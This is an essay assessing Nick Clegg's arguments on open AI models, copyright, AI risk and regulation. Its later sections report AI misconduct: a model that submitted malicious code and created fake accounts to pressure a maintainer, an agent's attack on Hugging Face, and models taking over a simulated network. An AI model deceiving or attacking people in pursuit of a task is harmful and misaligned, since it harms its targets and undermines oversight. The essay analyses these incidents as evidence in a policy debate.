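On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool on Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's leading research academy, who had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters into "ChatBIT", which was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. Researchers at a Chinese state aviation company had separately used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

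Meta's terms banned all this. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized", but Meta had little means of enforcing the ban. Reuters called the model Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out, so it may have been the leaked first Llama, which Meta had meant only for researchers. In that case the episode is weaker evidence about Meta's decision to release Llama 2 to everyone, though it still shows that nobody can take weights back once they are out.

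How much the Chinese army gained is unclear. The researchers said ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone was using it. Pineau pointed out that they had added only 100,000 military dialogues, a "drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. That comparison is a bit misleading, because adapting a finished model takes far less data than training one, which is why a free model is valuable.

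Meta then said that the role of one "outdated" version of Llama was "irrelevant", because China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake America and Chinese companies were releasing their own open models. This repeats the marginal-risk argument, which is convincing for a model this old. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disagreed and called for export controls.

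On 4 November, Clegg announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Oracle was using it to help technicians repair aircraft faster, and Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta would have no say in how the agencies used the model. Assaad (2024) argued in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the decision created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama.

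Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* suggested that the Reuters story had prompted the announcement. Meyer thought this unlikely, since nobody assembles that many partners in a couple of days, but he did see the announcement as an attempt to head off reactions like McCaul's.

Clegg's post also contains his most ambitious argument for open models. He predicted that one open standard for AI would spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, "whether the United States engages or not", and that banks, factories and governments would build on it. He argued that an American standard would be based on openness and accountability and serve American interests, and that China would supply the standard if America held back.

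The prediction that China would step in was a good one. The idea that a standard would give America much lasting influence is weaker. Standards usually last because switching is hard, and a company with programs written for Android can't easily move them elsewhere. Language models all take in text and give back text, so a developer can often replace one with another in days. Anyone can also retrain an open model, so its maker's values may not last. The Chinese researchers built on an American model without becoming any more accountable.

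Clegg could reply that American firms would still gain customers, expertise and early knowledge of how people use their models. That is plausible, and it may be enough to justify supporting open models. But these benefits are mostly commercial, and much smaller than the security benefit he claimed.

### Europeans' public posts

A dispute over Meta's training data made Clegg's enthusiasm for sovereignty awkward. Meta wanted to train its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of European adults. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to wait, and Meta paused the plan.

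At Chatham House, Clegg called the EU's position "perverse". He argued that a model has to train on European data to understand European languages, history and landmarks, and that Meta wanted only data that was already public, "nothing spooky". Without that data, he said, Europeans would miss out on products and end up with "hand me down AI models from California". He urged Britain, which had kept much the same privacy law, to be more nimble.

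European law protects personal data even when it is public. Meta claimed a "legitimate interest" in using the posts and let people opt out, while privacy campaigners said it should have asked for consent first. Regulators wanted clearer notices and an easier way to object. It matters that people can object before training, because removing one person's posts from a trained model is very hard, and once Meta has released the weights, it cannot remove those posts from other people's copies.

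The outcome was a delay. Meta said in September 2024 that it would go ahead with training in Britain. That December the EU's privacy regulators accepted that legitimate interest could sometimes justify training a model, and in May 2025 Meta began training on EU posts, with better notices and a simpler objection form. A German court refused to stop it. Clegg was right that a model needs local material to understand a place, but he made a request to wait sound like a ban. He also promised Llama's users control over data, but that promise never covered the people whose posts were used to train it.

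### "Not particularly squeamish"

Meta released another generation of Llama in April 2025, three months after Clegg left, but the models had a middling reception, and Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI division at enormous expense. The rebuilt division's first product, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Meta kept it closed. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because at first only selected partners could build on it. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The weakness in the "we can afford to" argument was that it left Meta free to keep its models closed.

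Meta returned to open release in August with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters that can run on a home computer. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that neither bans military use nor limits the number of users. That removes one of the two objections to calling Meta's models open source, but the objection about training data remains. On the same day, Zuckerberg asked for America to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which Alexandr Wang, its head of AI, called "the most capable US open-weight model to date", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*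 (2026).

Wang had to specify "US" in that sentence because the best open-weight models were Chinese. In the spring, Clegg had already told City AM, in *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*, that Britain had "an astonishing level of over-reliance on American tech" and should run open models on its own hardware. He said the leading open models were now all Chinese and that he "would not be particularly squeamish" about using them. They might not give a coherent account of Tiananmen Square, he said, but Britain could run them free of charge and customise them. Clegg had an interest in this advice because he had recently joined the board of Nscale, which plans a large data centre in Essex for this kind of work.

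The advice follows from what he said at Chatham House. A Chinese model on a British server doesn't have to send data to China, just as Llama doesn't have to send any to Meta. But running a model locally doesn't reveal what its makers trained into it. A subtle bias, or a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations, would be much harder to find than a slant on Tiananmen, which people know to ask about.

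It is harder to reconcile with his November 2024 post, in which he called it "essential" that the world's open standard rest on openness and accountability, and said this was why American leadership mattered. The nationality of the standard matters far less than he told Washington if Britain can safely customise a Chinese model, and if it can't, he should be a little more wary of the idea.

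## After Meta: superintelligence, copyright and regulation, 2025 to 2026

Clegg became an investor after he left Meta in January 2025. That December he announced he was joining Hiro Capital, a venture fund, as a general partner backing "spatial computing" in Europe alongside LeCun, according to HumanX's *Nick Clegg*, a speaker biography for a technology conference. In 2026 he joined Nscale's board and became an adviser to Efekta, an education company. Dunn (2026), in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, reports that more than 4.5 million students use Efekta's AI teaching platform, most of them teenagers in countries such as Brazil and Rwanda. Clegg has also invested in a laboratory that LeCun is setting up in Paris. Clegg is betting on world models, which learn how the physical world behaves instead of which word comes next. He told City AM that an LLM could talk to a household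 robot's owner, but that if it steered the robot "it would smash up the furniture".

These interests bear on most of what he now says about AI. Nscale gains if governments run models on local hardware, Efekta gains if schools welcome AI teachers, and Hiro gains if money flows into European technology. LeCun's laboratory has most to gain if language models reach a dead end. None of this shows that Clegg is insincere, and he was already calling language models stupid when his employer was spending billions on them. But language models are now the main rival to his own investment, so he has a financial interest in the view that they will not lead to superintelligence.

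He says Silicon Valley left him "somewhat radicalised" about Europe's dependence on American technology, according to The PIE News. Dunn asked whether he therefore regretted the sale of DeepMind, Britain's leading AI company, to Google in 2014, when he was deputy prime minister. Clegg said he did not, because America had offered the founders the fastest way to get money and computing power. Dunn also pointed out that a Swiss company ultimately owns Efekta and an Australian one owns Nscale. Clegg replied that Britain must "grow up" about what being completely British means.

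### Artists and prior consent

In the spring of 2025 the British government was proposing a copyright exception that would let companies train AI on certain books, songs and pictures without permission. Hundreds of artists, including Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, objected, according to Fortune's *British government under fire from hundreds of artists* (2025).

Clegg took the developers' side that May. He thought creators should have an easy way to opt out, but he could not see how a company would ask everyone first. The Decoder quotes him as saying that requiring companies to ask first would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight". In the fuller quotation in RouteNote's *Non-musician on AI*, he says this would happen if Britain did it "and no one else did it", a condition that the headlines mostly left out.

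Parliament was debating a milder proposal. On 12 May the House of Lords had backed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill by Beeban Kidron, a film director and peer. BCLP's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains that the amendments would have made AI companies disclose which copyright works they had trained on, with the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, enforcing the duty. They did not require companies to ask permission first. Still, British law has no general exception for commercial training, so a copyright owner who learned that a company had copied their work in Britain could sue. Disclosure would have pushed companies towards buying licences, and Clegg's objection makes more sense as a response to that likely effect than to the text of the amendments.

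Kidron denied that opponents of the government's plan were against technology. She complained that creators would help build AI without pay and then have to rent it back.

Clegg also said that asking permission in advance "collides with the physics of the technology itself", as quoted in TechSpot's *AI will die "overnight" if copyright permission is enforced*. A developer can train on any text it has a licence for, so the obstacle is the cost of finding and paying millions of owners, not the technology. That cost may be prohibitive for the open web, but it is much lower for music and publishing, because collecting societies and large publishers can license many works at once. An opt-out shifts the burden to the artist, who has to find out about each developer and can't control copies of a song that other people have posted.

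In his claim about killing the industry, Clegg was probably right that a strict rule in one country would drive training abroad. Getty Images, a photo library, sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its complaint about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. Getty lost most of its remaining claims in the High Court and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes.

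But training is only part of the industry, and by Clegg's own later account Britain does hardly any of it. In 2026 he told City AM that nobody "in their right mind" would train a foundation model there, and that nobody did. A consent rule would therefore have little existing training to stop. It could keep training from starting and hurt British firms that adapt existing models, but neither effect would come close to ruining the industry overnight.

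Clegg blames the absence of British foundation models on expensive energy and on the government's choice to side with rights holders. Ministers preferred a copyright opt-out until March 2026, only about a month before he said this, which weakens the second explanation. He could point instead to the older law, which never let commercial developers use copyrighted work freely. On energy, Dunn recalls that Clegg opposed new nuclear power stations in 2010 because they would not produce electricity until 2022.

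Neither side has won since. The bill became law in June 2025 without Kidron's disclosure duty. On 18 March 2026 the government said that an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. In August it responded to a petition for compulsory disclosure (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*) by promising to look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, was still asking which minister was in charge. In her letter (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), she complained that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended. Australia, meanwhile, was considering much the same exemption that Britain had dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

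Biga (2026) makes a better argument for Clegg's preference in *The Battle for Data*, an economic analysis that Meta paid for. He says that any rule trades gains for AI developers against gains for creators, rather than speaking of balance, as is usual. He favours the EU's opt-out because it spares developers from licensing every item while leaving owners some control, though he thinks it needs a standard machine-readable format. He adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces. That protects a songwriter from a close copy of her song, but not from a model trained on her work that floods the market with new songs in a similar style, which many musicians fear.

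### *How to Save the Internet*

Clegg published a book about technology and politics in September 2025. Its main proposal for AI is for the United States, India and Europe to agree on common rules. Albergotti (2025), in *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*, reads the book as a rebuke to people in Washington and Silicon Valley who think America can beat China and keep dominating technology. According to the summary in Buxton Opera House's *Sir Nick Clegg*, Clegg accepts that new laws for the big platforms are essential but opposes dividing the internet along national borders. Thought Economics' *How to Save the Internet* quotes him calling "ludicrous" the view, shared by Donald Trump and Silicon Valley, that all regulation holds back innovation.

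There is a good practical case for common rules. Fortune (2026) describes countries piecing together their own AI laws, some of which conflict. A company that sells the same model in Delhi, Berlin and Chicago would rather document and test it once, and so would a small company that can't afford three legal departments.

Getting the three to agree would be difficult. Clegg's plan needs the support of an American government whose view of regulation he considers ludicrous. It also leaves out China, whose open models he is happy for Britain to use. If a Chinese developer outside the agreement released a model for anyone to download, it would reach every member country within hours. Members could still regulate companies that build products on the model, which would have some value.

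Albergotti noted that the book is full of praise for Zuckerberg and would disappoint anyone hoping for a tell-all. Dunn, writing more about Clegg's career than his book, doubted that Clegg was a good judge of long-term consequences, citing university tuition fees and nuclear power. Dunn's criticism is a reason to check Clegg's forecasts, but it doesn't settle whether common rules are a good idea.

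### "Very versatile and very stupid"

In October 2025 Clegg warned that the boom in AI investment could end in a market correction. The boom continued into the following spring, when a fundraising round backed by the chipmaker Nvidia valued Nscale at $14.6 billion. Clegg's warning is hard to refute because it had no date. Even if a crash came, it would be little evidence about the technology itself, since the internet kept growing after internet shares collapsed in 2000.

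Clegg's view of AI had changed little since 2023, when he called it "quite stupid" in an interview. In March 2026 he called it "very versatile and very stupid" and described talk of superintelligence as "hand-wavy". He went further in October, saying it was "just nonsense" that AI would turn into a Terminator-style robot and "zap us all" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*).

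Several technology leaders had given the kind of warning Clegg objected to. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build models that could improve themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Others shared Clegg's impatience with such warnings. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the worries "made up".

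Calling AI systems "very stupid" was hard to defend by the end of 2026. In November, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of AI. Many people had considered this 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed the most important open problem in mathematics. A system that contributes to such a proof can solve hard problems, whatever else it lacks.

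Clegg could still make the narrower claim that a language model might prove theorems and yet be very bad at walking a robot around a sofa. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, so a model can try many times and learn from its failures. There is no such check for managing a school or calming an angry customer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made this distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describing a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

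This supports the word "stupid" but not the reassurance, because breaking into computers is also a task with a checkable answer, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. In December the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It found that these two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at the start. They would do worse against a well-run company. But no model had beaten the institute's smaller and weakly defended network until April, and such fast progress weakens Clegg's assurance in 2023 that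 there was time for the guardrails to develop.

The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, bears on Clegg's view that models have no will of their own. In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says nobody came to harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Internet access was on and the cyber safeguards were off, so this was hardly normal use. But the model still deceived a real person in pursuit of a task, which is a problem whether or not it "really" wanted anything.

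That same month an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had revived the comparison with Skynet, the military computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. Fortune rightly wrote that Skynet "is not at hand". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, told Democracy Now! that the agent was a "canary in the coal mine". More than 1,100 scientists and senior AI staff had asked the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems, a request that doesn't depend on a threat from cyborgs. By arguing against the film's scenario, Clegg answered the least plausible version of the worry and did not address the more ordinary one, that people will hand important work to capable systems they can't reliably control.

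The evidence that most helps Clegg comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning pursuing goals their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, which supports the view that today's models are not about to kill us. But METR reached this conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough, it will grow as they improve unless safeguards improve too.

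Clegg's description of superintelligence as "hand-wavy" is easier to defend. There is no agreed test for it, and companies use the word freely to raise money and recruit staff. Meta itself named its rebuilt AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Even without a definition, regulators can worry about a $168 break-in.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a sceptical case without calling the models stupid. They accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they doubt that this must end in superintelligence, and argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend on people and organisations, which change slowly. They want institutional reform and more work on making society resilient to AI risks. Clegg would do better to adopt this position, because his examples of missed forecasts, such as the truck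 drivers, fit it well and it doesn't depend on his being right about what the models can do.

### The EU AI Act

Clegg has never admired the EU's AI Act. On 24 September 2026, at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam, he called it a "dog's dinner". According to Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, he argued that the European Commission proposed the law before ChatGPT existed, and that when generative AI arrived, lawmakers added new parts instead of asking whether they needed a different law. He compared this to building a plane in flight. He also complained that 27 national authorities apply the EU's privacy law, GDPR, to a technology it was not written for, and that Germany alone has 17.

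His history is mostly right. The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, with strict duties for uses such as screening job applicants. A model that can do almost anything is hard to classify that way. But EU governments had started drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, so the additions were less panicked than he suggests.

His more specific objection is that the Act makes a model's developer answer for what other people later do with it. This is largely wrong for most models. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". If another company turns the model into a tool for screening job applicants,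 that company must meet the strict rules for high-risk systems. Those rules do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The objection has more force for the largest models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The biggest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, took nearly four times that. Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks that could spread through products other people build with them. This makes developers consider how others will use their models, but it is a duty to take precautions and doesn't make Meta guilty of every crime that someone commits with Llama.

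This duty is harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI, because OpenAI can monitor its customers and cut them off. Clegg sees this as unfair to open models. One could equally argue that a developer who gives up all control after release has more reason to be careful beforehand.

### "Marking your own homework"

At the same event in Amsterdam, Clegg told the CNN journalist Hadas Gold that AI laboratories could not go on regulating themselves. Constantin reports him saying that "marking your own homework" for another decade or two "ain't going to happen", and that letting the laboratories voluntarily do their own thing was "not going to work". In 2023 Clegg had represented Meta when it made voluntary promises at the White House, although even then he agreed that someone should regulate AI.

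His reason was political. He described an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI, most visible in the many American data-centre projects that developers had cancelled, and expected it to get worse without baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody. He also described a "power paradox" in which generative AI gives each person more power but costs so much to build that it concentrates power in a few hands. He was repeating his old complaint about clammy hands, but now he also called for rules.

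Clegg therefore agrees with Huang about the danger and with Amodei and Altman about the need for outside rules. These positions are consistent, because a government can regulate an industry that the public doesn't trust without believing that its products might end the world. But the reason for regulating affects what the rules contain. Published standards and a complaints process might calm an angry public but would do little to stop a dangerous model from getting out.

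Clegg said the standards he wants would not necessarily include testing before release. There is a case for not requiring it. Tests can miss problems that millions of users will find in a week, a compulsory test may delay useful products, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. The owner of a closed model can also withdraw it if something goes wrong.

Yet Meta promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models before release, so on this point Clegg now asks less of the law than his company once offered voluntarily. His doubt is hardest to reconcile with the open-weight releases he has spent years defending, because no regulator can recall an open-weight model if a test after release finds that it can break into company networks.
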